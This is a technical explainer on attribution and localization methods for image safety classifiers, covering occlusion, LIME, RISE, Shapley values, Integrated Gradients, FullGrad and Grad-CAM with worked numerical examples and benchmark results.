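# Localizing which parts of an image make a safety classifier flag it

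## What it means to ask why an image was flagged

A safety classifier is a model that scores an image, or an image together with its text, for content policy violations. Social networks run them on uploads, and companies with image generators run them on finished pictures before the user sees anything. People who assemble training data use them to find material to report or leave out. When the score passes a threshold, the classifier flags the image. Depending on the platform, the image is then removed, put behind a warning screen, or sent to a human reviewer's queue.

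Localization methods try to mark the part of an image responsible for a flag, since the flag itself doesn't include a location. They often use an attribution map, a heatmap that gives each pixel or region a number for its contribution to the classifier's score. But "responsible" has several meanings, which can refer to different parts of the same image. Distinguishing them requires some background on how the classifiers work and how often they make mistakes.

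### Kinds of safety classifier

The simplest design is a single image network, which developers train end to end on labelled pictures to turn pixels into a number. One example is NudeNet, a nudity detector built around the convolutional network Xception. Such models tend to be fast but narrow. In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested NudeNet on images of weapons, gunmen, cigarettes, violence and self-hanging. Its accuracy was zero in all five categories because it had never been trained on them.

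A cheaper route starts from an image encoder that someone else has already trained. The usual choice is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) compared five conventional classifiers in *UnsafeBench*, a benchmark of about 10,000 images, and four of the five had CLIP inside. The encoder turns an image x into a list of numbers f(x) and stays frozen, while developers train or define only a small scoring model on top. In its simplest form the score is

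s(x) = σ(w · f(x) + b),

where training sets the weights w and the offset b, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Q16, one of the four, instead compares f(x) with two learned text vectors, one for morally positive images and one for morally negative ones. In either case f(x) summarizes the whole picture, so the small model on top has no direct record of where anything was. A localization method has to work back through the encoder or probe the system from outside.

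The newest design is the guard model: a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text, put to work as a safety classifier. The policy is now part of the input, so an operator can change the rules by rewriting a paragraph. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe a small example with 3 billion parameters. It receives an instruction, a yes/no question such as whether the content promotes violence, and the image. The model then assigns raw values z to "yes" and "no" as possible next words, and the score is

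s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)).

Other guards return only a label, and some add a rationale, a stated reason for the verdict. Rationales raise separate problems, which a later section covers. SafeVision can return a label alone in about 0.07 seconds per image, or a label with an explanation in about 0.31 seconds. The form of the output matters for localization because an investigator can see a numeric score fall as parts of the image are removed, whereas a label shows no change until the verdict flips.

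### Thresholds and errors

The classifier flags an image when its score reaches a threshold chosen by an operator. A false positive is a flag on an image that the policy allows, and a false negative is a forbidden image that the classifier doesn't flag. Lowering the threshold catches more forbidden images but adds false positives, and raising it does the reverse. Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of forbidden images that the classifier flags. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high.

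On UnsafeBench, where about two in five images are unsafe, the best classifier in 2024 was OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4V, with an overall F1 of 0.709. It did well on sexual images (0.847) and badly on hateful ones (0.423). Q16 scored 0.533 on hateful images, missing more of them than GPT-4V did (31 percent versus 14 percent) but wrongly flagging fewer of the safe images (17 percent versus 43 percent). Both failed to flag a tattooed swastika. The labels are less reliable than these scores suggest, because the three authors who annotated the images reached only moderate agreement on what counts as unsafe (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement).

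Newer guards do better on the same benchmark, though it is hard to say by how much. *SingGuard* (SingGuard Team, Ant Group, 2026) tested 15 models on it. F1 was 0.842 for GuardReasoner-VL, a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and 0.800 for the best version of SingGuard's own model. The team had included UnsafeBench's training images in its training data, which presumably helps on the held-out ones. GPT-5.1 scored 0.543 in the same comparison, well below the 2024 figure for the much older GPT-4V. Differences in set-up probably explain much of that gap. Qu and colleagues took a majority vote over three prompts, two of which spelled out the category definitions, and GPT-4V fell to 0.61 on the prompt without them.

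Scores on one collection of images are also a poor guide to scores on another. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, found that the guard QwenGuard-7B scored 84.6 out of 100 on the benchmark that came with its training data and 43.6 on UnsafeBench. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FVH-Bench*, tested five dedicated guards on 500 generated images that are dangerous because of what they help someone do, such as a child-friendly cartoon poster with unsafe medication advice. The guards caught between 1.6 and 44 percent of them.

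Real traffic is harder still because nearly all of it is harmless. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, hand-labelled 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky and judged 2.7 percent unsafe. Bluesky's own moderation system made no wrong flags on this sample but caught only 12 percent of the unsafe posts. Shieldstral, with Bluesky's policy in its prompt, caught 96 percent, but it flagged about a third of all posts, and 93 percent of those flags were wrong. The same model wrongly flagged none of the 200 harmless images in FVH-Bench. The general-purpose Gemini 3.5 had the best F1 in the study, yet 45 percent of its flags were wrong. The sample had only about 27 unsafe posts, so the recall figures are rough, but the low precision is clear. Anyone who reviews flags from a high-recall guard will spend much of their time looking at acceptable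 images and wondering why the classifier flagged them.

### Three questions behind one heatmap

Suppose someone photographs a kitchen counter with a chef's knife on a board and, beside it, a cloth stained red with tomato sauce. The platform's policy forbids visible blades. Its classifier gives the picture a score of 0.82, above the threshold of 0.5, and flags it as "weapon". (These numbers are illustrative.) A reviewer sees the knife and concludes that it explains the flag.

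*Where is the forbidden content?* It is the knife. A person could answer this question from the image and the policy alone, without running the classifier. The answer changes with the policy. If the platform exempted kitchen tools, the same picture would contain no forbidden content and the flag would be a false positive. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this dependence. It pairs 265 images with an average of 7.55 policies each, and for 262 of the images the correct verdict is "block" under some policies and "pass" under others. Llama Guard 4 got 51 percent of the verdicts right, about the same as random guessing, while GPT-5.4 got 68 percent and people got 89 percent.

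Finding which pixels the score depended on requires testing the classifier. A common method is masking, which means replacing a region with black, blur or other filler to see how the score changes. Masking the knife lowers the score from 0.82 to 0.78, while masking the tomato sauce stain lowers it to 0.56. The score therefore depends much more on the stain than on the knife, perhaps because red smears often accompanied violence in the training images. If so, the stain is a shortcut feature, one that goes with the label in the training data but is not what the policy forbids.

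*Which change would reverse the verdict?* Masking both the stain and the knife lowers the score to 0.48, below the threshold of 0.5, and clears the image. Masking the stain alone leaves the score at 0.56, so the image stays flagged. A region that reverses the verdict when masked is called a counterfactual region, and in this image it covers both objects. The answer also depends on the threshold. If the operator had set it at 0.6, masking the stain alone would have cleared the image, even though the classifier and its score would be unchanged.

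Let s be the score, t the threshold, and x∖R the image x with region R masked. The dependence question is how large s(x) − s(x∖R) is for each region R. The reversal question is which region R, preferably a small one, brings s(x∖R) below t. The forbidden content is a region defined by the policy, without reference to s. The three regions often coincide, which lets people treat them as one, but they don't have to. A heatmap over the kitchen photograph would look much the same whichever question its maker meant to answer.

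In some datasets, the location of the forbidden content is known because of how the images were made. Piao and colleagues used an image editor to turn unsafe images into safe versions that differ only in the offending region, for example by replacing a weapon with a camera. A classifier whose score depended on the weapon should change its verdict between the two versions. The models they tested did poorly. Under one of the two policies meant to match mainstream norms, the best F1 in their main comparison was 37 out of 100. F1 falls both when a model misses the unsafe version and when it flags the safe one, so the score doesn't show how often a verdict depended on the wrong part of the image. Still, the poor results show that knowing where the harm is gives little assurance about what the classifier responded to.

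### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithful explanations, which accurately reflect a model's true reasoning process, from plausible ones, which convince people. For an image classifier, a faithful explanation matches what the decision depended on, and a plausible one looks right to a person whether or not it is faithful. In the kitchen photograph, a heatmap centered on the knife is plausible but unfaithful. One centered on the stain is faithful, but a reviewer might well dismiss it as a glitch in the explanation software.

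Jacovi and Goldberg argue that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous, and that when an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. The same reasoning applies to safety classifiers, because a reviewer will discard a bad explanation that looks wrong, but the heatmap on the knife gives the reviewer a reason to trust a classifier that will later flag images of pasta.

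Plausibility is much easier to measure than faithfulness, because a rater can judge it by reading the explanation and looking at the image. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate several guards' explanations from 0 to 10 for precision, conciseness and consistency with the image, and SafeVision scored 8.99. None of those criteria compares the explanation with what the verdict depended on, so a guard could get full marks for describing a knife well even if its verdict depended on something else. Faithfulness has no direct test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process, so researchers rely on stand-in measures with differing assumptions, and their conclusions vary with the task and the model. A later section covers the tests available for images.

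### Who wants the answer, and for what

How much faithfulness matters depends on how the explanation is used. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) makes this point about language models, and it applies at least as strongly to image safety classifiers.

A moderator usually has only seconds to decide whether a flag is right. The mark they need is the one on the forbidden content, because they have to apply the policy and don't have to understand the classifier. A reliable mark might also protect moderators from some of the psychological toll of disturbing images, which Xu and colleagues cite as a reason to automate moderation, by letting them inspect only the marked part of an image with the rest blurred. But if the mark only shows where a person would expect to find trouble, it may make the moderator more likely to uphold flags that deserve a second look.

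Developers who debug a model need to know what the score depended on, even if the answer looks odd. The stain is a valuable finding for them because it helps predict many other mistakes. Even a faithful heatmap may not be enough, because a score can also depend on properties that aren't confined to one region, such as style or layout. Qu and colleagues grouped the images that classifiers got wrong and noticed that many AI-generated ones were in a painterly style or consisted of several small pictures in a grid. When they applied these properties to images that the classifiers had correctly flagged, accuracy generally fell as the style grew stronger or the grid finer.

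Someone appealing a removal wants to know which rule the image supposedly broke and where, and also what to crop or cover so that the picture can go back up. These are the location question and the reversal question, and they have different answers for the kitchen photograph. Faithfulness matters here because the platform uses the explanation to help justify its decision. An appellant who is told that the image was flagged for the knife, covers the knife, and is flagged again with a score of 0.78 has reason to feel cheated.

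Finally, some systems blur part of an image and publish the rest. They need the outline of the forbidden content, but not an explanation of the classifier's decision. Giving them a map that faithfully shows which regions raised the score would be a mistake. In the kitchen photograph, the system would blur the tomato stain, and with the threshold at 0.6, the blurred image would pass the classifier's check even though the knife is still fully visible.

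## Removing parts of the image and watching the score

Masking parts of the image and comparing scores, as with the kitchen photograph, is the most direct way to find out what a score depended on. Anyone who can submit images and read scores can do this, even with a commercial service that keeps its model secret. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 published explanation methods are variations on this idea. The methods differ in how they remove a region, which output they track, and how they summarize the results, usually as one number per region.

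If an image is divided into n regions and D is the set of all of them, v(S) denotes the classifier's score when only the regions in the set S are visible. Then v(D) is the score of the original image, v(D∖{i}) is the score with region i hidden, and v(∅) is the score with everything hidden. The filler that replaces hidden regions can itself change the score, because it makes the image look unlike an ordinary photograph.

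### Sliding windows

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether an image network recognized objects or merely their surroundings. They slid a gray square across each photograph and recorded the network's output at every position, a technique now known as occlusion. The importance of the region under the square is the drop in score:

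a_i = v(D) − v(D∖{i}).

In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and the most likely label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, covering the wheel lowered the score most, even though the strongest feature in a late layer responded to text on the bodywork. A strong response inside the network was therefore a poor guide to what the output depended on.

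Occlusion takes one classifier call per window position, plus one for the original image. On an image 224 pixels square, a 64-pixel window that moves 8 pixels at a time has 21 positions in each direction, or 441 in all. With 3-pixel steps, the total is 2,916. Window size also matters, since a small window leaves most of an object visible and a large one blurs the map. *Grad-CAM* (2016), a paper mainly about gradients, compares windows from 10 to 90 pixels wide and settles on 35 as a compromise. It also shows places where covering the image raises the score, so the values in an occlusion map can be negative.

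In 2016 Ryan Compton tried two window experiments on a safety classifier, an early nudity model from the company Clarifai. As Clarifai's *What convolutional neural networks look at when they look at nudity* explains, both used a 64-pixel window that moved 3 pixels at a time across a photograph of the model Lena Söderberg. For the first map, Compton cut out each window and sent only the crop to the classifier. Each pixel p then received the average score of the crops that contained it:

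c(p) = average of s(crop of W), over all windows W containing p.

For the second map, Compton hid the window and sent the rest of the picture:

o(p) = average of 1 − s(x∖W), over all windows W containing p.

The value o(p) equals the average drop in score plus 1 − s(x), which is the same at every position. The second map is therefore an ordinary occlusion map with a constant added.

The crop map showed large red areas over Söderberg's body because the model tended to call any crop full of skin unsafe. This doesn't show whether the whole photograph's score depended on those areas. A close-up of a forearm can look like nudity without surroundings that show it is a forearm, and a classifier that resizes its input also enlarges the crop. Occlusion removes a patch but keeps its surroundings, and measures how much the score drops. The two maps can also disagree in the other direction, since a strap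 or a hem might score zero as a crop but still change how the classifier scores the skin around it.

Compton's published code masked the image on the user's own computer and sent the masked copies to Clarifai's public interface for scoring. It used steps of 48 pixels and came with a warning that small steps would lead to thousands of calls. Compton found the maps too blurry to show what had gone wrong in training. Only a technique that used the network's internals revealed the model's shortcut features.

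### Two weapons

Redundancy is a bigger problem than blurriness. Suppose an image shows two pistols on a table and scores 0.95 with both visible, 0.90 with only one visible, and 0.05 with neither. Hiding both pistols lowers the score by 0.90, but hiding either one alone lowers it by only 0.05. The occlusion map is therefore almost blank, and someone reading it might conclude that something else in the picture caused the flag.

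A small drop after removing one region therefore doesn't show that the region is irrelevant, because another region may be enough to keep the score up. Scoring each pistol alone overcounts instead. v({i}) − v(∅) is 0.85 for each pistol, so the two values add up to 1.70 when there is only 0.90 to explain.

Real images fairly often contain redundant evidence, so a classifier can stay confident after a patch that was sufficient on its own is removed. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes images in which one small patch was enough for the network to recognize the object, yet removing that patch didn't reduce its confidence. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) counted the sets of patches that were each sufficient for a confident classification, and found about two per image when the sets could not overlap and about five when they could share one patch.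 Both papers studied object classifiers, but redundancy is probably at least as common in flagged images, which often contain several exposed bodies or more than one weapon.

The remedy is to hide several regions at once, but n regions have 2^n combinations. With 50 regions, that is more than 10^15, so practical methods test a sample of them and summarize the results.

### LIME and RISE

The method LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, builds a simple model that imitates the classifier near one image. It first cuts the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It then grays out random selections of them, scores each altered image, and fits a linear model to the scores by choosing b and w to minimize

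Σ_z π(z) · (v(z) − b − Σ_i w_i z_i)².

Here z_i is 1 if superpixel i is visible and 0 if it is gray, and the coefficient w_i is the importance of superpixel i. The weight π(z) = exp(−distance²/σ²) is larger for altered images closer to the original. LIME also limits how many superpixels can have a nonzero w_i (ten in Ribeiro and colleagues' image examples).

With equal weights on the four versions of the pistol image, the fit gives each pistol 0.45, so LIME reveals an effect that occlusion missed. But the result depends on π. If the full image has weight 1, each image with one pistol 0.5, and the image with neither 0.1, the coefficient falls to 0.21. As the weight of the image with neither approaches zero, the coefficient falls to 0.05, the same as with occlusion. The linear fit also describes this classifier poorly. With equal weights, it predicts 0.70 for one pistol, where the true score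 is 0.90, and an impossible 1.15 for two.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a linear model may be unfaithful where the classifier is strongly nonlinear, and suggested reporting how well it fits the sampled scores. They also noted that no selection of superpixels can explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". The user chooses the sample size, which sets the number of calls to the classifier. In 2016, explaining one prediction from Inception, a large image network, took about ten minutes. Because the sample is random, a second run can give different coefficients, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook this uncertainty.

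RISE does without superpixels and without a fitted model. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, started from a 7 × 7 grid and switched each cell on or off with equal probability. They enlarged the grid smoothly to the size of the image, shifted it by a random amount, and used it to dim the picture. After N such masks, the importance of pixel p is

a(p) = (1 / (N · E[M])) · Σ_k s(x ⊙ M_k) · M_k(p),

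where M_k(p) runs from 0 (black) to 1 (fully visible), ⊙ multiplies image and mask pixel by pixel, and E[M] is the average mask value. In effect, a(p) is the average score of the masked images in which p is visible.

If the masks hide each pistol half the time, independently of the other, RISE gives each pistol a value of (0.90 + 0.95)/2 = 0.925. It gives a patch of blank wall 0.70, the average score over all four versions, even though the wall doesn't affect the score. RISE values are therefore meaningful only in comparison with the rest of the map. Covert and colleagues attribute this to RISE ignoring the average score when a region is hidden. Subtracting that average (0.475 for a pistol) gives each pistol 0.45, known in game theory as the Banzhaf value, and gives the wall zero.

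Petsiuk and colleagues ran RISE with 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another, and still reported noisy maps for some images, especially where objects varied in size. They compared methods by insertion, which adds pixels back to a blurred image from most to least important and averages the score along the way. On ResNet50, RISE scored 0.727, LIME 0.694 and a sliding window 0.662. The comparison was uneven because RISE used 8,000 calls per image and LIME used 1,000.

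### Shapley values

The choice of weights in LIME can seem arbitrary, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed to settle it with a result from game theory. Imagine starting from a fully hidden image and revealing the regions one by one in some order. Each region gets credit for the change in score when it appears. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

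φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ D∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in S come before i. In one of the two possible orders, the left pistol appears first and raises the score from 0.05 to 0.90, a credit of 0.85. In the other, it appears second and raises the score from 0.90 to 0.95, a credit of 0.05. Its average credit is 0.45, and the right pistol gets the same.

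The two values add up to 0.90, which equals v(D) − v(∅). Shapley values always add up this way, and Lundberg and Lee proved that they are the only additive scores that satisfy this and two other conditions. The first is that a missing feature gets no credit. The second is consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a region contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the region's value must not fall.

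The choice of method matters much less when regions are not heavily redundant, as the kitchen photograph from the previous section shows. Masking the stain lowered the score by 0.26, and masking the knife lowered it by 0.04. If the two objects are the only regions, their Shapley values are 0.28 and 0.06, so the ranking stays the same and the sizes are similar.

Shapley values still lose information. Hiding the left pistol only lowers the score to 0.90, though a user who sees its Shapley value of 0.45 might expect 0.50. Both pistols would also get 0.45 from a classifier that scored 0.50 with one pistol visible, or from one that scored 0.05 with one visible and 0.95 with both. These three classifiers would respond very differently to someone cropping the picture, so the results of single and joint removals are worth reporting next to the Shapley values.

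Exact computation needs all 2^n scores. One shortcut is to average over a random sample of orders, as *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) describes. Each order costs about n calls, so 100 orders of 50 regions cost about 5,000. The same paper found that a regression gave much more accurate estimates for nonlinear models. Lundberg and Lee's version, Kernel SHAP, is LIME with the weights

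π(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With these weights and no limit on the number of nonzero coefficients, the fitted coefficients are the Shapley values, provided that the regression covers every set. In practice it runs on a sample.

The calculation also works for inputs other than pixels. *Text or Image?* (Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues, 2024) applied it to classifiers of hateful memes, treating each piece of text and each image patch as a region. The text accounted for 83 percent of the contribution on average, and for 52 percent after the researchers added automatic image captions to the training data. They supported the first figure with a second experiment, in which they changed either the words or the person shown in memes about well-known people. The classifiers responded to changed words but tended to keep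 their verdict when the person changed, even with a swap as drastic as Anne Frank for Adolf Hitler. A heatmap over the picture alone would therefore miss most of what such a classifier's score depends on.

### Searching instead of sampling

Recent methods spend their calls on promising combinations. Greedy search starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the region that helps most, until it has ranked them all. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, adapted this to VLMs with a method called EAGLE. It tracks the probability of chosen words in the model's answer, which for a guard model could be the "yes" in reply to a policy question. For each candidate set it adds two quantities:

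F(S) = v(S) + [1 − v(D∖S)].

The first is high if the set is enough to produce the answer, and the second is high if the answer fails without it. With v(S) alone, the first pistol adds 0.85 to the score and the second adds only 0.05, so the search might rank the second pistol no higher than a random bit of background. With F, which uses both, each pistol adds 0.90.

Ranking n regions this way requires testing n(n + 1)/2 sets, or 2,080 for 64 regions. Scoring each set both ways takes a little over 4,000 calls. In Chen and colleagues' tests on questions about images, EAGLE took roughly three to four minutes per image with models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, while a gradient method took 12 to 21 seconds. EAGLE used less memory and ranked regions more faithfully by their measures.

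*PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) roughly halves the number of calls. It scores all remaining regions once, discards the weak ones, and picks several from a short list before scoring everything again. The table gives results for ImageNet photographs cut into 50 regions and classified with CLIP ViT-L/14. HSIC is another method that uses random masks.

| Method | Calls per image | Insertion, correct predictions | Insertion, wrong predictions |
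|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 5,000 | 0.636 | 0.413 |
| HSIC | 1,536 | 0.676 | 0.404 |
| Greedy search | about 1,750 | 0.824 | 0.684 |
| PhaseWin | about 870 to 1,030 | 0.799 | 0.642 |

The last column is the closest to a false positive, because it measures how well each method finds the regions behind a label that the classifier got wrong. The encoder is also relevant, because Xu and colleagues describe a widely available detector of sexual images, from LAION, that takes its input from CLIP ViT-L/14. But the comparison favors the search methods, since they choose regions by nearly the same quantity that insertion measures, and this may explain some of their lead.

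Greedy search can also miss regions that matter only together, because it evaluates one addition at a time. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, which searches over whole sets. It draws many random sets of a fixed size, keeps those with the highest scores, makes their regions more likely in the next draw, and repeats. Starting greedy search from the best set raised the insertion score on CLIP ViT-L/14 from 0.843 to 0.868, with slightly fewer calls than greedy search alone. For a small VLM answering yes/no questions about objects, the score rose only from 0.931 to 0.935, and each image still took about 4,000 calls. SafeVision takes 0.07 seconds per label, so that many calls would take nearly five minutes if run one after another. This is practical for an appeal or a debugging session, but not for every flag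 in a moderation queue.

VLMs also complicate removal. *Peek-a-Boo Reasoning* (2025) masked the regions needed to answer questions about images and found that some models still described the missing content. Llama-3.2-90B-Vision did this the most. If a guard model also fills gaps from context, its score may barely change when a gray box covers a weapon. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) instead leaves the pixels unchanged and blocks the language part of the model from using the tokens that represent a region. This avoids strange-looking images but requires access to the model's internals. Some information about the region may also remain in neighboring tokens, because the image encoder has already mixed information between patches.

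Testing combinations also helps with guard models that return only a label. Let v be 1 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe", with the threshold at 0.5. Hiding either pistol alone doesn't change the label, so the occlusion map is blank. Each pistol still has a Shapley value of 0.5, because whichever one is added first changes the label from safe to unsafe.

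## Gradients and class activation maps

Every masking method needs many calls to the classifier. Anyone who has the model's weights can get a map much faster from gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes as a pixel or an internal value changes. One pass forward through the network and one pass back give the gradient for every pixel. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that on CLIP, RISE took 6.2 seconds per image and the gradient method Grad-CAM took 0.011 seconds. But a gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change to the image, while masking makes a large one.

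### Input gradients

The simplest map, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented as a "saliency map", gives each pixel p the size of its gradient:

g(p) = |∂z / ∂x_p|.

Here z is the logit, the raw value that σ maps to a score between 0 and 1. For a small scoring model on top of CLIP, z = w · f(x) + b. For a guard model that compares "yes" with "no", z = z_yes − z_no. If g(p) is large, a slight change in the brightness of pixel p would change the logit a lot. Because g(p) is an absolute value, it doesn't show whether brightening the pixel raises or lowers the logit.

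Some software differentiates the score s instead of the logit z. The chain rule gives ∂s/∂x_p = s(1 − s) · ∂z/∂x_p, so every pixel's value is multiplied by the same factor and the pattern stays the same. But the factor is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 and only 0.0099 at a score of 0.99, so the most confident flags get the faintest maps unless the software rescales each one.

In the kitchen photograph, the input gradient shows how the logit would respond if the tomato stain became slightly redder, not how it would respond if the stain were gone. These responses can differ greatly when the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from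 1 to 0.

The photograph of two pistols has the same problem. Suppose the pistols fade in from black, with visibilities a and b between 0 and 1, and the score is

s = 0.05 + 0.85a + 0.85b − 0.80ab.

This formula reproduces the four scores in the previous section. With both pistols fully visible, the gradient with respect to a is 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.05. That equals the drop in score from hiding one pistol, so the gradient map misses the redundant evidence just as occlusion does.

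Input gradients also tend to look speckled. A common remedy is SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over several copies of the image with random noise added. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares it with 12 other methods on older and newer kinds of image network. Averaging makes a cleaner picture, but if the score is nearly flat around the original image, most of the slightly noisy copies will have small gradients too.

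### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution was to collect gradients along a path instead of at a single point. The user picks a baseline x′, an image meant to contain nothing of interest, and blends it gradually into the real image x. The contribution of pixel i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂s(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα,

where α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the full image). In words, it is the pixel's total change multiplied by its average gradient along the way. The contributions always add up to the difference in score:

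Σ_i IG_i = s(x) − s(x′).

This property is called completeness. For the pistols, the path raises a and b together from 0 to 1, so each pistol gets the average of 0.85 − 0.80α, which is 0.45. The two contributions add up to 0.90, the difference between the score with both pistols and with neither.

Each pistol's Shapley value was also 0.45, but the two methods don't always agree. For example, if a function outputs the smaller of its two inputs, and the inputs are 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change in output to the smaller input, while the Shapley calculation splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues regard the choice between them as somewhat subjective. Integrated Gradients needs less computation, since 20 to 300 gradient calculations usually bring the sum of its attributions within 5 percent of the true difference in output. A user can check this by adding up the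 values in the map.

The contributions can also be positive or negative. Sundararajan and colleagues studied a network that grades eye disease from retinal photographs and found positive contributions around the edges of lesions and negative ones inside them. Showing the absolute value of an input gradient would hide that distinction.

The result depends on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one with a score near zero and no visible content, and they use a black image for object recognition. But the factor (x_i − x′_i) is zero wherever the image matches the baseline. A black baseline therefore gives no credit to the pixels of a completely black pistol, however much the score depends on them. A white baseline gives those pixels credit, but gives none to white pixels.

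A more realistic baseline can be worse. In Piao and colleagues' edited pairs, a camera replaces a weapon, so the baseline is a safe version of the same photograph. Only the edited pixels differ, so they get all the attribution. A tomato stain that appears in both versions gets exactly zero, even if the classifier relies heavily on it. The map therefore explains only the difference between the two scores, not everything that led the classifier to flag the original.

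The baseline's own score is also worth checking. If a safety classifier gives a black baseline image 0.30 and the flagged image 0.95, the map accounts for only the 0.65 difference. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that contributions along any path from the same baseline add up to the same difference, so changing the path doesn't help.

### Sensitivity, contribution and FullGrad

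Input gradients measure sensitivity, or how the output responds to a small change. Integrated Gradients measures contribution, or how much of the output each input accounts for. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, show how far apart these can be. Their example has two inputs. The output is x₁ + 3x₂ while both are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ once both exceed 1. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives these results:

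| Input (x₁, x₂) | Sensitivity to x₁ and x₂ | Contribution of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3 and 1 | 2.5 and 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 3 and 1 | 4 and 4 |
| (4, 4) | 3 and 1 | 10 and 6 |

The output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂ in every row, yet x₂ contributes more in the first row. Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive, but it seems less strange if the two columns are for different users. A developer who wants to know which small edits would change the score needs the sensitivities, and someone explaining the score an image received needs the contributions.

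Srinivas and Fleuret also proved that no map with one number per input can, in general, do both jobs. Even a linear model w · x + b has one more parameter than it has inputs, so a map of the inputs has no place for the bias b. Deep networks have biases in every layer, and these can't be collapsed into one constant. FullGrad therefore counts them too. For networks built from ReLUs (units that replace negative values with zero), the logit splits exactly into

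z(x) = Σ_i x_i · ∂z/∂x_i + Σ_j b_j · ∂z/∂b_j,

where the b_j are all the biases in the network. The flat function from earlier shows how this works. Written as a − max(0, b − x) with a = b = 1, it has an output of 1 at x = 2. The input's term is zero, the term for b is zero, and the term for a is 1. The account is complete, but it assigns the whole output to a constant inside the network, which wouldn't help a moderator.

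In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, the bias terms have positions and can be drawn. To make a heatmap, FullGrad takes the absolute values of the input term and each channel's bias terms, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, enlarges them to the size of the image, and adds them up. After these steps, the terms no longer add up exactly to the classifier's score. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) points out that the practical version also drops the biases of fully connected layers, which have no position. The absolute value matters most for safety work, because a region that lowered the score lights up just like one that raised it. Srinivas and Fleuret mention drawing the positive and negative parts separately, which seems the better default for a safety classifier.

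In *Image Safeguarding*, Bethany, Wherry and colleagues (2024) used FullGrad on unsafe-image classifiers to decide which regions to try masking first, because a high FullGrad value alone doesn't show that altering a region would change the classification.

### A Grad-CAM calculation

*Grad-CAM* starts from a different complaint about pixel-level maps. Two popular variants of the input gradient produced nearly identical pictures for "cat" and "dog" in the same photograph. Grad-CAM instead uses the last convolutional layer, which consists of many channels. Each channel is a small grid that records how strongly some pattern appears at each position. The method first gives channel k a weight, the average gradient over its cells:

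α_k = average over all cells (i, j) of ∂z/∂A^k_ij,

where A^k_ij is the channel's value in cell (i, j). It then adds up the weighted channels and replaces negative results with zero:

L_ij = max(0, Σ_k α_k · A^k_ij).

Suppose a nudity classifier has two channels on a 2-by-2 grid, one responding to bare skin and the other to medical equipment. The photograph shows a patient on the left and a monitor and drip stand on the right. The classifier multiplies each skin cell by 0.5 and each equipment cell by −0.3, then adds the results. The gradient is therefore 0.5 in every skin cell and −0.3 in every equipment cell, so these are also the channel weights.

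| Cell | Skin | Equipment | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 1 | 3 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 4 | −1.2 | 0 |

The weighted sums add up to 1.1, which is the classifier's logit and corresponds to a score of 0.75. For a classifier this simple, the fourth column accounts for the logit exactly, but the heatmap shows only the fifth column, which adds up to 2.7.

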